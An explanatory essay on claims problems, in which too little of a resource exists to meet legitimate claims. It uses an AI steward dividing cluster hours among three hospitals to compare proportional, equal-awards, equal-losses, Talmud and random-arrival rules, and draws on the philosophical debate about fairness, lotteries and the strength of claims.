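# How an aligned AI should divide resources when legitimate claims exceed supply

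## The problem an AI steward faces when claims exceed supply

A claims problem arises when several people are each entitled to part of a resource and there is not enough of it to meet every claim. For example, a failed firm may owe its creditors more than it owns, or a parent may promise the children more in a will than the estate contains. Economists also call this the bankruptcy problem and have studied it formally since 1982. An AI system in charge of a shared resource can face it as easily as a judge or an executor can.

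Suppose an AI system manages a computing cluster that three research hospitals share. It has promised 100 hours of computing time to Hospital A, 200 to Hospital B and 300 to Hospital C, for a total of 600, and all three promises are valid. Then equipment fails, leaving only 400 hours. A second failure later cuts this to 200, while the promises remain unchanged. None of the hospitals has lied about what it is owed, and no repair will come in time.

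The three hospitals hold promises for 1.5 times the 400 hours, which is an ordinary level of excess demand. Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power* reports that partner projects at that Australian centre asked for 1.6 times the available capacity on conventional processors and 1.4 times the capacity on graphics processors. Those projects were requesting time, though, while the hospitals already have a right to it. ACCESS, which allots time on research computers funded by the US National Science Foundation, uses merit review when demand exceeds supply. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) scales requests for conventional processors by the application's score and the size of the request, and in its 2025 round it gave nothing to applications scoring below 2.1 out of 5. These reviewers decide who will become entitled to time. The hospitals'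 AI has to divide the hours after the entitlements have been granted, when there are too few hours to meet them all.

### The problem stated exactly

A steward is the person, institution or AI that divides a resource on behalf of the claimants and keeps none of it. A claim is the amount a claimant is entitled to, which may differ from what it wants, needs or could use. Hospital C's claim is 300 hours, even if it could get by on 250 or use 500. The endowment, which some papers call the estate, is the amount available to divide. A claimant's award is the amount it receives, and its loss is the rest of its claim. If Hospital A claims 100 hours and receives 70, its award is 70 and its loss is 30.

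The economist William Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, gives the standard model. Each claimant i has a claim cᵢ, which is zero or more, on an endowment E, and the claims add up to at least E. The list of claims together with the endowment is the claims problem. A division of the endowment is a list of awards xᵢ that meets three conditions:

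- no award is negative (xᵢ ≥ 0), so the steward never asks a claimant to pay in;
- no award exceeds the claim (xᵢ ≤ cᵢ);
- the awards add up to the endowment (x₁ + … + xₙ = E), so the steward neither holds hours back nor promises hours that do not exist.

Thomson's definition includes the case where the claims exactly equal the endowment. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) excludes it because there is no dispute when everyone gets their full claim.

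These conditions rule out some divisions but leave most of the decision open. With 400 hours to divide, Hospital C must receive at least 100, because A and B together cannot receive more than the 300 hours they are owed. With 200 hours, any one of the three hospitals could receive nothing. In whole hours, 15,251 different divisions of the 400 satisfy all three conditions. The count is the same for 200 hours, because dividing 400 hours leaves 200 hours of losses, and there are as many ways to spread 200 hours of losses over these claims as 200 hours of awards.

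A rule is a method that picks one division for every claims problem, whatever the claims and endowment. If a steward divided the 400 hours without a rule, it would have to start again when the supply fell to 200, and the hospitals couldn't tell whether it had treated them the same way both times. Following a rule commits the steward in advance and lets the claimants check its arithmetic.

### Why good intentions do not settle the division

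Here, a steward is aligned if it wants no share for itself and tries to do what the people it serves would endorse on reflection. Such a steward does not skim hours for its own purposes, hide part of the supply, or favor the hospital that employs its operators. It may seem that it could simply be fair, without a theory of division.

The hospitals' interests conflict even when the steward is unselfish, because every permitted division distributes the same 400 hours. Giving one hospital an extra hour means taking an hour from another. None of the 15,251 permitted divisions is better for all three hospitals than any other, so the steward cannot choose among them just by wanting to benefit everybody.

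A wish to treat everybody alike cannot settle the division either. Suppose Hospital A proposes that each hospital get the same number of hours, up to what it is owed. Hospitals A, B and C would then get 100, 150 and 150 hours. Hospital C replies that all three should bear the same loss, 66⅔ hours each, which would give them 33⅓, 133⅓ and 233⅓. Both proposals apply one standard to everyone, and people could defend either in good faith, yet A gets three times as much under its own proposal as under C's. The choice matters much less to B. Proportional shares and the Talmud rule, which combines the two proposals, give different answers again.

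A steward that sent the hours wherever they would do the most good would stop treating the promises to the hospitals as binding. Hospital B would hold 200 hours on paper and lose them whenever someone else's project looked better. Perhaps the hospitals would have agreed to that arrangement if anyone had offered it at the start, but it isn't the one they have. Dividing by benefit is still a serious suggestion. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) compares decisions that allocate purely by predicted benefit with decisions that must also satisfy some definition of fairness, and shows that the benefit lost to fairness can grow without limit. The size of the loss depends heavily on the definition, and it stayed within a bound under an adapted version of proportional fairness and a variant of equal opportunity.

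Another way out is to decide that one of the claims is invalid. In *Networks of Rights in Conflict*, the game theorist Barry O'Neill (2014) describes a common view that rights never truly conflict, so if they seem to, one of them is not real. He objects that this leads to extreme outcomes that exclude some parties entirely. If the steward cancelled Hospital B's claim, it could give A and C their 400 hours in full and record no shortage, but B would get nothing. Some claims are invalid, and a steward should check for them before it divides anything. But it should not conclude that a claim is invalid just because the claims exceed supply.

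The remaining half of the definition is what the hospitals would endorse on reflection. Reflection might bring them to agree, but nothing guarantees it. People with no stake in any particular shortage have been reflecting on this problem for more than forty years, and *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* recounts how they have characterised one rule after another to try to decide which is fairest. The designers of many AI systems bypass the question by giving them a single quantity to maximise. *Computable Fairness* (2026) criticises systems that share out computing power for this, and argues that fairness has to be an operating requirement from the start instead of an ethical review after the fact.

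### Whether scarcity survives advanced AI

This problem could be temporary. If AI makes production cheap enough, the hospitals will have more hours than they can use, and no steward will have to turn down a legitimate claim. Metavert's *post scarcity* traces this hope to John Maynard Keynes, who speculated in 1930 that technological progress would eventually solve the "economic problem" of production. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, finds its current version in two phrases from the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and "intelligence too cheap to meter".

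The hope is reasonable for many goods, and farming offers a precedent. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, yet food has become cheaper and more plentiful. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas uses this history to argue that when technology ends scarcity in one place, it appears in another. As people grow richer, he thinks, they spend more on things whose value depends partly on other people not having them. Economists call these positional goods, and making more of them can't satisfy demand because exclusivity is part of what people pay for. Imas reports an experiment, run with Kristof Madarasz, in which people's willingness to pay for a product roughly doubled once they learned that a random group of others would be barred from buying it. The product was identical, and the buyers were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off. In later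 work with Graelin Mandel, exclusivity added 44% to the value of art prints made by people and still added 21% to prints made with AI.

Other limits are physical. Plentiful ideas do not create land, which the economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *The Ultimate Scarcity*, names as the first bottleneck. The supply of energy can grow enormously and still be finite at any given moment. According to *how to make the future better*, a country or company that reached the solar system's unclaimed resources might command a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to Earth. The essay treats this as a reason to worry more about who gets what, since whoever arrived first could make a temporary lead permanent.

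Computing capacity is the limit that directly affects the hospitals. The Mises Institute, a free-market advocacy body, observes that computers working on one objective cannot serve another at the same time, and that people tend to attempt more as efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for their output, at current prices, grows roughly tenfold. If supply and demand started level and both trends held, supply would cover about a third of demand after one year and about a ninth after two. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain and expects higher prices and smaller, more efficient models to absorb part of the gap. Demand at a given price is also not strictly a claim. But a claims problem depends on the ratio of claims to endowment, and a larger endowment does not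 lower that ratio if people's promises to each other grow just as fast.

People inside the richest companies also face shortages. Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) report in the Wall Street Journal article *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* that Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer and, less than two years later, cut the computing power of one of his teams in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

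Another objection is that scarcity will persist but won't matter much. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a half-joking post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a future in which a few oligarchs own the galaxies. He argues that ordinary people would still be fine, because Anthropic's chief executive has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, so at worst each person would own a terraformed moon. He thinks it would be silly to spend one's life trying to get a moon 20% bigger than the neighbours'.

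The weak point in this argument is the pledge. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) consider a world where the owners of the machines support everyone else by custom, and say that, to their knowledge, nobody proposes relying on such a custom. In their account, immense output does not settle who receives it or who controls the capital behind it. People also disagree about what resources are for. Alexander's case works if an extra unit is soon worth very little, like another room in a mansion. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong post of July 2026 about a similar scenario, argues instead that usable energy ultimately provides years of life and computation for one's own mind, and that the number of years rises almost in proportion to the resources. Someone with a thousand galaxies could then live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. Nobody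 knows which view is right for the far future. But when three hospitals are short of computing time, each lost hour probably means an analysis that is not run, and a bigger cluster opening next year does not add hours this month.

Markets don't make the steward unnecessary, because the hospitals can trade hours among themselves only once they have them. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that people who worry about the far future underrate the ordinary combination of free markets and democratic government, much as Marx did when he foresaw a crisis that never came. Prices do ration scarce things well. But Hospital A has three times as much to sell if it starts with 100 hours as it does if it starts with 33⅓, and prices don't determine which of these it starts with after the steward has promised more than it can deliver.

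### How the formal study began

Societies have long faced this kind of shortage when settling debts and inheritances, and ancient and medieval jurists left rulings on particular cases. According to Thomson, formal study began in earnest with O'Neill's *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982; working paper 1980). O'Neill collected historical disputes, including one over four sons sharing an inheritance, and proposed a mathematical representation that fitted them all, then used it to derive rules both from stated principles and from game theory.

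Under one of O'Neill's rules, claimants arrive one at a time, each takes its full claim or whatever remains, and the results are averaged over every possible order of arrival. Three hospitals can arrive in six orders. With 400 hours to divide, Hospital A gets its full 100 hours in four of them and nothing in the two where B and C both arrive first, so its average is 66⅔. Hospital B averages 116⅔ and Hospital C 216⅔. A judge might have thought of this division for one particular family, but O'Neill's rule gives an answer for any number of claimants and any endowment, so other people can prove things about it.

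In 1985, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud* showed that a single rule explains three Talmudic rulings. Thomson attributes the field's rapid growth partly to luck in the model. Many interesting rules are easy to define in it, and several principles that are too strong to satisfy in other division problems are compatible with many of these rules. The same mathematics covers the reverse case, in which a group must share the cost of a project it can jointly afford. More recent work, reviewed in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026), treats the world's remaining carbon budget as an endowment and countries' emissions as claims on it. As *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* points out, nearly all of this literature takes the claims, such as the 100, 200 and 300 hours, as given from outside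 the model.

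## What makes a claim legitimate

The hospitals in the example were promised 100, 200 and 300 hours, but a hospital could also ask for hours on other grounds. It might want or need more. Hospital C might think it deserves a bonus because its engineers kept the cluster running all winter. Hospital B might have a project that would save more lives per hour than any at A or C. The steward has to know which of these grounds give a hospital a claim before it divides the hours.

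### Wants, needs, deserts and good uses

Much of the philosophical work on this question starts from John Broome's essay *Fairness* (1990). For Broome, a reason to give someone a good is a claim when it is a duty one owes to that very person. Needing the good sometimes creates such a duty, but merely wanting it does not. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, imagines needing an onion to cook dinner. A neighbour he has helped in the past may owe him one, but hardly anyone else does. Similarly, a patient's need for a scan gives her a claim against a health service that has undertaken to treat her, but probably not against a clinic abroad.

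Hooker (2005), in a paper also called *Fairness*, doubts that need matters in its own right. He imagines two people who would benefit equally from a good, one who needs it and one who doesn't but is worse off overall. He thinks helping the worse-off person matters more, and concludes that need is a stand-in for being badly off.

Desert is harder to classify because people reward it in different ways. Hooker points out that the best candidate gets the whole job, and that the first company to patent a medicine takes the profits even if a rival developed it a few months later. He thinks prior agreements presumably determine when the most deserving person takes everything and when each gets a share. On that view, Hospital C's winter of maintenance earns it extra hours only if the hospitals had agreed to reward maintenance with hours.

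People usually don't have a claim to a resource just because giving it to them would do the most good. If a hiker with one aspirin meets two strangers with headaches, he has a reason to give it to the one in more pain, but neither stranger has a right to help from him in particular. The philosopher William Godwin disagreed, holding in a passage that Hooker takes from Broome that everyone has a right to whatever would produce more benefit in their hands than anywhere else. If he was right, welfare is the only standard, and claims add nothing to it.

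Even when someone plainly has a claim, people can disagree about what it is a claim to. Piller gives the case of young and old patients competing for scarce treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patient's claim is stronger, but if sick people have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference. The steward could face the same problem with a contract. Suppose better software cuts the time Hospital A's study takes from 100 hours to 50. A still has a claim to 100 hours if that is what it was promised, but only to 50 if it was promised enough time to finish the study.

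### Broome's theory of fairness

Broome's argument for how to treat competing claims has four premises:

1. Some reasons for giving a person a good are duties owed to that person, and these are her claims.
2. Claims belong to separate people. Adding them up and letting the heavier side win would fail to respect that separateness.
3. Fairness concerns how far one person's claim is satisfied relative to other people's, so equal claims call for equal satisfaction.
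4. A stronger claim calls for more satisfaction than a weaker one, but the weaker claim still calls for some.

He concludes that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, though he adds that he does not mean "proportion" too precisely. The three hospitals received the same kind of promise, so their claims are equally strong and each should get the same fraction of what it is owed. The claims total 600 hours and only 400 are available, so each hospital gets two thirds of its claim, which is 66⅔ hours for A, 133⅓ for B and 200 for C.

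The step from equal to unequal claims is the weakest. Piller, who defends the theory, concedes that the argument for it "is not watertight", because the equal cases fit another principle just as well, that equal claims should be treated equally but the stronger of two unequal claims should be satisfied. He rejects this principle for divisible goods because, if two people produce something together and one contributes more, it seems unfair to him that she should take all of it.

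More strangely, Premise 3 implies that it would be perfectly fair for the steward to switch the cluster off and give nobody an hour, since this would satisfy all three claims equally, at zero. Broome accepts this. He thinks it would still be wrong, because people's claims ought to be satisfied as well as satisfied proportionally, but he doesn't count that duty as part of fairness. Hooker finds it hard to believe that this would be fair. If he promised £50 each to Jack and Jill, had the money, and burned it, he thinks he would have treated them equally but unfairly. Piller replies with the example of a lecturer who secretly marks essays by throwing dice. The students can complain that he ignored their work. But if he marked one essay properly, its author would have a further complaint, since the other students had a chance of a lucky throw and this student did not. Piller thinks morality needs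 a purely comparative idea to explain the further complaint, whatever people call it.

The dispute is partly about the word "fair", since Broome, Hooker and Piller would all tell the steward to leave the cluster on. But it affects how one justifies the standard model of a claims problem, which requires the awards to add up to the endowment. Hooker holds that fairness requires this, whereas a follower of Broome has to justify it on other grounds.

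Hooker also objects to how Broome handles rights that forbid an action outright, such as a patient's right to keep his own liver. Broome treats these rights as a part of justice separate from fairness. Hooker replies that a doctor who takes the liver does treat the patient unfairly, and that nobody should respect such rights proportionally, by violating everyone's to the same degree. The steward should therefore exclude some things from the pool it divides. If Hospital A owns one of the machines in the cluster and merely lets the others use it, the steward should return that machine to A before dividing the rest. Hooker also warns that the theory can become circular. If a claim is defined as the kind of reason that calls for proportional satisfaction, then the statement that fairness satisfies claims proportionally is true by definition.

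The theory also applies only once claims exist. Suppose the cluster's director promised Hospital C 300 hours because he plays golf with its head of research. Giving every hospital two thirds of what it was promised would fully meet Broome's standard, but Hospital C would still benefit from the favouritism. It seems natural to call the original promises unfair, but a theory about how to satisfy claims has trouble explaining why, unless the hospitals already had a claim to be treated even-handedly when the promises were made. Similarly, a steward that takes over existing promises can divide resources fairly relative to those promises but unfairly by a standard that also covers how they were made.

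### The size of a claim and its strength

Hospital C's claim is three times as large as Hospital A's, but that doesn't make it three times as strong. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) distinguishes a claim's size from its strength. The size, which the paper calls the claim's amount, is how much it would take to satisfy the claim in full. The strength is how weighty the reason for satisfying it is, compared with the reasons behind other people's claims. In the paper's example, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio. He has promised to repay both men, so their claims differ in size but are equally strong.

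Now suppose that Hospital A needs its 100 hours to set drug doses for patients already on the ward, while B's work and Hospital C's 300-hour study of old records could wait until next year. Suppose also that the steward has a duty to consider urgency, and that this makes A's small claim twice as strong as each of the others. Under Broome's formula, the share of A's claim that is met must then be twice the share met for B or C. A cannot get more than 100% of its claim, so the others cannot get more than 50%, and the awards are 100, 100 and 150 hours. That leaves 50 of the 400 hours idle. If the equipment had never failed and all 600 hours were available, the awards would be the same and 250 hours would be idle, although the steward could have kept every promise.

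In *How to be absolutely fair Part II* (2024), Wintein and Heilmann prove from a case of this kind that no rule can always divide everything, never pay anyone more than their claim, and also satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Their solution is to give up the proportion to strength when the three conflict, and to keep as much of it as possible. Writing sᵢ for the strength of a claim and cᵢ for its size, each claimant gets

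xᵢ = min(λ·sᵢ·cᵢ, cᵢ),

where λ is whatever number makes the awards add up to the endowment. With 400 hours, λ is 0.6. Hospital A would be due 120 hours but stops at its claim of 100, and B and C get 120 and 180, which is 60% of what each is owed. With only 200 hours nobody reaches the ceiling. A gets about 57 hours, B the same and C about 86, so A's claim gets exactly twice the satisfaction of the others.

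This joins Broome's theory to the economists' model, but it relies on Wintein and Heilmann's assumption that fairness includes satisfying claims as well as comparing them. They assume this because most recent writers in this tradition accept it. The conflict is also a problem for Hooker, who wrote that fairness requires "the greatest possible proportionate satisfaction of claims". Wintein and Heilmann point out that this phrase, read literally, leads back to the division that leaves hours idle.

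A practical steward would probably worry more about how anyone decided that A's claim is twice as strong as the others. Piller discusses the objection, due to Kirkpatrick and Eastwood, that people can almost never calculate how strong a claim is. He thinks it is sometimes easy, as when one person put nine hours into a shared task and another put in one. But when he compares losing an arm with losing a finger, he can only say that the stronger claim deserves between about 75% and 98% of the weight. Such imprecision would change the hospitals' awards a good deal. If A's claim is three times as strong as the others instead of twice, its award from 200 hours rises from 57 to 75. The hospitals can check a promise of 100 hours against a document, but they have no document that shows how strong the claim is, and each has an obvious interest in calling its own work urgent.

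### Ranked claims

Insolvency law mostly ranks creditors instead of measuring the strength of their claims. A bank that lends against a firm's building has security, so if the firm fails, the bank is paid from the sale of the building before anyone else. If the price doesn't cover the loan, the bank normally joins the ordinary creditors for the remainder. The details vary by country, but the costs of the proceedings and certain wages and taxes often come next. Suppliers and lenders without security then share what is left pro rata, so each gets the same fraction of its debt. Shareholders come last and usually get nothing.

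A method of this kind is a priority rule. It ranks the claimants and gives each one its full claim, as far as the endowment lasts, before the next gets anything. When several claimants share a rank, the steward needs another rule to divide what is left for them, which in insolvency is normally the proportional rule. If the hospitals were ranked A, B, C, they would get 100, 200 and 100 of the 400 hours. If they were ranked C, B, A, then C would get 300, B would get 100 and A would get nothing. O'Neill's rule gives each hospital the average of what it would get under all six rankings without ties.

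A claim's rank and its strength can look alike until the supply falls. The table shows what A, B and C receive under three treatments of Hospital A's claim.

| Treatment of A's claim | 400 hours | 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the others | 66⅔, 133⅓, 200 | 33⅓, 66⅔, 100 |
| Twice as strong | 100, 120, 180 | 57, 57, 86 |
| Ranked first, B and C sharing pro rata | 100, 120, 180 | 100, 40, 60 |

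With 400 hours, a claim of double strength and a claim of first rank pay A exactly the same. With 200, the ranked claim still pays in full, and B and C bear the whole of the second breakdown. (Wintein and Heilmann call their strength-weighted method the "absolute priority rule". The name is unlucky, because insolvency lawyers use it for the ranking of creditors. The philosophers' rule gives priority to a kind of fairness, and no claimant comes first under it.)

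Hooker argues that lenders should rank equally by default. In his example, Joe has agreed to pay Jack £400 and Jill £800 but has only £600. Hooker says Joe should pay Jack £200 and Jill £400 if neither agreement ranks one debt below the other. His reason is that lenders generally benefit from knowing they will recover at least an equal portion of their money. The usual defence of giving secured lenders priority also appeals to what lenders knew beforehand. A bank typically charges less interest in return for security, and in many countries other lenders can look up that security in a public register before they lend.

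Neither defence helps a steward that invents a ranking after the equipment fails. If A's contract gave it priority on the cluster, and B and C could have read that before signing their own contracts, then A's rank is part of what all three are owed. If the steward moves A to the front because dosing patients seems more important than old records, it is judging the strength of the claims, and it should be ready to explain how much more important dosing is and why B and C should absorb every further loss.

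### Goods that cannot be split

Proportional shares are useless when there is one kidney and two patients who will die without it. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asked when fairness requires choosing by chance here, and he later offered his theory of fairness as the best explanation of why a lottery can be fair.

Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. A coin toss treats their claims equally by giving them equal chances, but the outcome is unequal because only one of them gets the kidney. Giving it to one patient without a toss would be less fair, because both the procedure and the outcome would be unequal. Throwing the kidney away would be fairer than either, because neither patient would get it. Broome therefore recommends a lottery only when the benefit of using the resource outweighs the unfairness of the unequal outcome, as it clearly does with a kidney.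 Piller thinks the benefit may not outweigh the unfairness when two children would each rather give up a family outing than see the other win the choice of where to go.

Piller complains that several critics have attacked a different argument, which treats a 50% chance of a kidney as a kind of half share. He agrees that this argument fails. A coin toss divides the chance equally, but one patient still gets the whole kidney.

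The harder objection concerns unequal claims. Broome suggested weighting the lottery so that each person's chance matches the strength of their claim. Hooker imagines a single dose of medicine that could save either one person's life or another person's little finger, and supposes that the life is about a thousand times more important. In a weighted lottery, the person who might lose a finger would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the medicine. Hooker cannot see how it could be right to take that risk with the other person's life, or how the person who might lose a finger could complain of unfairness if there were no lottery.

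Piller replies that a weighted lottery is fair in its procedure but can still have a very unfair result, and that one has to weigh the two. If the claims stand at 51 to 49, giving the weaker claimant no chance seriously slights her, and letting her win does little harm. At 90 to 10, she loses only a small chance if there is no lottery, while her winning would badly wrong someone with a claim nine times as strong. So he would hold a lottery in the first case and satisfy the stronger claim in the second. This answers the finger objection to Broome's theory, but the theory no longer specifies where between those cases a steward should stop using lotteries. Hooker also explains the ordinary coin toss more simply, as giving people with equal claims equal chances because that is the best substitute when they cannot have equal shares. If that explanation is enough, lotteries support treating equal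 claims equally but don't support giving unequal claims proportional chances.

Saving more people can also justify overriding a fair procedure. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that when one must choose between saving five people and saving one, tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose, but one should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that a person who loses a lottery should be able to hear, truthfully, not only that the odds were even but also that the result could easily have gone the other way. A steward that takes its random numbers from a list drawn up last year might fail this test, even though no patient could have predicted the result.

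Many goods that look indivisible can be divided. Hooker notes that two owners can take turns, or sell the thing and split the money. For goods that come in several whole units, such as seats in a parliament, Wintein and Heilmann have argued that the methods for apportioning seats can divide fairly without weighted lotteries. Computing time is easy to split, but the work that uses it may not be. Suppose Hospital B's simulation produces nothing unless it runs for all 200 hours, so its proportional award of 133⅓ hours would be worthless. The steward could instead give B a two-thirds chance of its full 200. If B wins, A and C share the other 200 hours and get 50 and 150. If B loses, they get their full 100 and 300. On average the three hospitals receive their proportional awards of 66⅔, 133⅓ and 200 hours, and B's hours are never wasted.

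### What one number per person leaves out

The economists' model includes only the endowment and the size of each claim. It is Wintein and Heilmann's model without the strengths of the claims, although some economists have since added weights back. The economists' model also leaves out the rank of the claims and any information showing that B's 133⅓ hours would be worthless.

The model also leaves out why the hospitals have claims. Suppose that, instead of being promised hours, they had built the cluster together, paying in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. Each would then have a claim to a share of the whole cluster in that ratio, and 400 hours would again be divided into 66⅔, 133⅓ and 200. The two cases differ if a repair raises the supply to 900 hours. Hospitals that were promised hours get 100, 200 and 300, and none of them has a claim to the remaining 300. Hospitals that built the cluster together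 get 150, 300 and 450. Wintein and Heilmann distinguish a debt, which someone ought to pay in full no matter who else is waiting, from a stake in a joint product, which was only ever a claim to part of it.

Sometimes even the size of each claim is unclear. In another of their examples, Anton sells pizzas for 10 and Bernard sells ice creams for 6. They also sell a joint ticket for both at 14, and Anton sells two thirds of these tickets. If each man has a claim to the whole 14, with a strength that depends on his price and his ticket sales, Anton gets 10.77 per ticket, which is more than he charges for a pizza alone, and Bernard gets 3.23. If each man's claim is capped at his usual price, and its strength depends only on ticket sales, they get 10 and 4. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different decisions about what each man has a claim to.

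A single number can reasonably describe each of the three hospitals' claims if the promises came on the same terms, none outranks another, and every hour is useful by itself. Even if the claims are equally strong, that doesn't settle how to divide the hours. Wintein and Heilmann, like most writers on Broome's theory, measure satisfaction as the fraction of a claim that someone receives, so his formula leads to equal fractions. Hospital A's proposal of equal hours and Hospital C's proposal of equal losses also treat equal claims equally, by other measures of satisfaction. *How to be fairer* (Heilmann and Wintein, 2015) showed that the proportional method advocated by Curtis, one of Broome's successors, does not follow from a general principle of fairness.

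## Equal awards, equal losses, proportional shares and the Talmud rule

A steward that wants to treat the hospitals alike still has to decide what to make equal. It could grant the same fraction of every claim (the proportional rule), give every hospital the same number of hours (equal awards), or cut every claim by the same number of hours (equal losses). The Talmud rule combines equal awards and equal losses.

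The rules are easier to compare if we picture the endowment as water. Each hospital has a glass vessel that holds exactly its claim, and thin tubes join the vessels at the bottom. When we pour in the endowment, the water settles at one level throughout, and the amount in each vessel is that hospital's award. Only the shape and position of the vessels change from rule to rule. The political scientist Marek Kaminski worked out the vessels for the Talmud rule, according to *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*. The other three rules need only plain cylinders.

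The table shows what Hospitals A, B and C receive at four supply levels. It includes O'Neill's random arrival rule, which averages each hospital's award over every possible order of arrival.

| Rule | 400 hours | 300 hours | 200 hours | 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 66⅔, 133⅓, 200 | 50, 100, 150 | 33⅓, 66⅔, 100 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Equal awards | 100, 150, 150 | 100, 100, 100 | 66⅔, 66⅔, 66⅔ | 20, 20, 20 |
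| Equal losses | 33⅓, 133⅓, 233⅓ | 0, 100, 200 | 0, 50, 150 | 0, 0, 60 |
| Talmud | 50, 125, 225 | 50, 100, 150 | 50, 75, 75 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Random arrival | 66⅔, 116⅔, 216⅔ | 50, 100, 150 | 33⅓, 83⅓, 83⅓ | 20, 20, 20 |

### Proportional shares

The proportional rule gives each claimant

xᵢ = λ·cᵢ,

where λ is the endowment divided by the total of the claims. With 400 hours and 600 hours of claims, λ is two thirds. When the supply falls to 200, λ falls to one third. The vessels for this rule are all the same height, but C's holds three times as much as A's because its base is three times as large, so the three are always equally full.

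Thomson credits the proportional rule to Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that in a just distribution, the shares stand in the same ratio as the people who receive them. He says quarrels begin when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. But he adds that people disagree about how to compare the recipients. Democrats compare them by free status, oligarchs by wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats by excellence. The principle therefore doesn't determine anyone's share until somebody decides what to measure.

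He is more definite in the next chapter, *Of that which is just in correction*, where he says that people who divide a common fund should take money out in the same ratio as they put it in. This rule would cover hospitals that had built the cluster together. In the same chapter he applies a different standard to private transactions, under which the parties count as equals and only one's gain and the other's loss matter. Aristotle is therefore a better authority for dividing a joint investment than for dividing an insolvent debtor's assets.

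The usual argument for dividing debts proportionally is that every dollar of debt should be treated the same way. *Game Theory in the Talmud* (Aumann, 2002) attributes this argument to modern law, which "looks at dollars rather than people". When 400 hours remain, each promised hour is worth 40 minutes, so no hospital can complain that its promised hours counted for less than another's. According to *Lorenz comparisons of nine rules for the adjudication of conflicting claims* (Bosmans and Lauwers, 2007), the proportional rule is the most common in practice. That may be partly because the sum is easy to check.

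Aumann does not think it is the only reasonable rule. He writes that equal division makes good sense when the estate is smaller than the smallest debt, because nobody can get more than the whole estate and one might ignore any part of a debt above that amount. If only 60 hours are left, for example, each of the three hospitals could claim all 60 under its promise, yet the proportional rule gives C 30 and A only 10.

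How much this matters depends on what the size of a claim represents. If Hospital C paid three times as much as A for its promise, its 300 hours reflect what it gave up, and the equipment failure doesn't reduce that sacrifice. If the promises were free and only limited how much each hospital could use, it is harder to see why a limit nobody can reach should affect the division.

The adjusted proportional rule partly meets the objection. It first gives each claimant whatever would remain if all the others received their full claims. It then caps each outstanding claim at the remaining endowment and divides that endowment in proportion to the capped claims. With 400 hours, A and B claim 300 in total, so C first gets 100. The outstanding claims on the other 300 hours are 100, 200 and 200, and the final awards are 60, 120 and 220. With 60 hours, all three claims are capped at 60 and each hospital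 gets 20.

### Equal awards

Under the equal-awards rule each claimant gets

xᵢ = min(cᵢ, λ),

with λ again set so that the awards add up to the endowment. Here λ is simply the water level. The vessels have equal bases and stand on the same floor, and they are 100, 200 and 300 units tall.

The twelfth-century jurist Maimonides explained the procedure with debts of these sizes in his legal code, available in English as Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Creditor and Debtor*. The three creditors share the first 300 of the debtor's property equally, so the one owed 100 is paid in full and withdraws. The other two share the next 200 equally, the one owed 200 withdraws, and anything further goes to the last. With 400 hours, all three hospitals get 100, A withdraws, and B and C split the remaining 100, for a total of 150 each.

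Maimonides applied this rule only among creditors who had no precedence over one another. If the debtor owned land when he borrowed, the earliest lender collected from it first. Maimonides reported that some of the Geonim, the earlier heads of the Babylonian academies, had ruled for proportional division instead. Jurists have therefore disagreed about these two rules for at least eight hundred years.

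Equal awards divides the supply equally among the hospitals, rather than in proportion to their claims, but gives none more than it is owed. This makes it the best of the rules for small claimants. Hospital A gets its full 100 hours as long as the supply is at least 300, half the total promised. The rule is especially attractive if each hospital would spend its first hours on its most important work, because the steward would then cover every hospital's essential work before any hospital's less important work. But this argument depends on how much good the hours do, and it would fail if A's work turned out to be trivial.

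Hospital C has a strong complaint. From 400 hours it gets 150, the same as B, although it was promised 100 hours more. C loses half of what it was promised, while A loses nothing. In effect, A has the priority of a secured lender in a bankruptcy, though nobody granted it. At 300 hours or below, the differences between the promises have no effect, and this is the second kind of quarrel Aristotle described, in which unequals get equal shares. Whether C is right depends, as before, on whether the larger promise reflects something C gave in return.

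### Equal losses and duality

The equal-losses rule cuts every claim by the same amount, so that

xᵢ = max(0, cᵢ − λ).

This time λ is the common loss. With 400 hours available, the shortfall is 200, and each hospital loses 66⅔. With 200 hours available, the shortfall is 400, and an equal split of the loss would take 133⅓ from each hospital. A claims only 100, so it gets nothing, and B and C lose 150 each.

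The vessels are the same as for equal awards, but now they hang with their rims level. C's vessel reaches the floor, B's ends 100 units above it and A's ends 200 units above it. The first 100 hours all go to C, and B and C share the next 200 equally. Hospital A receives nothing until the supply passes 300 hours, when equal awards would already have met its claim in full.

For small shortages, equal losses can seem the most natural rule. If the cluster loses 30 hours out of 600, each hospital gives up 10, and people would probably describe that as an equal sacrifice. For severe shortages, the rule is very harsh on small claimants, since C gets all the hours when only 60 remain.

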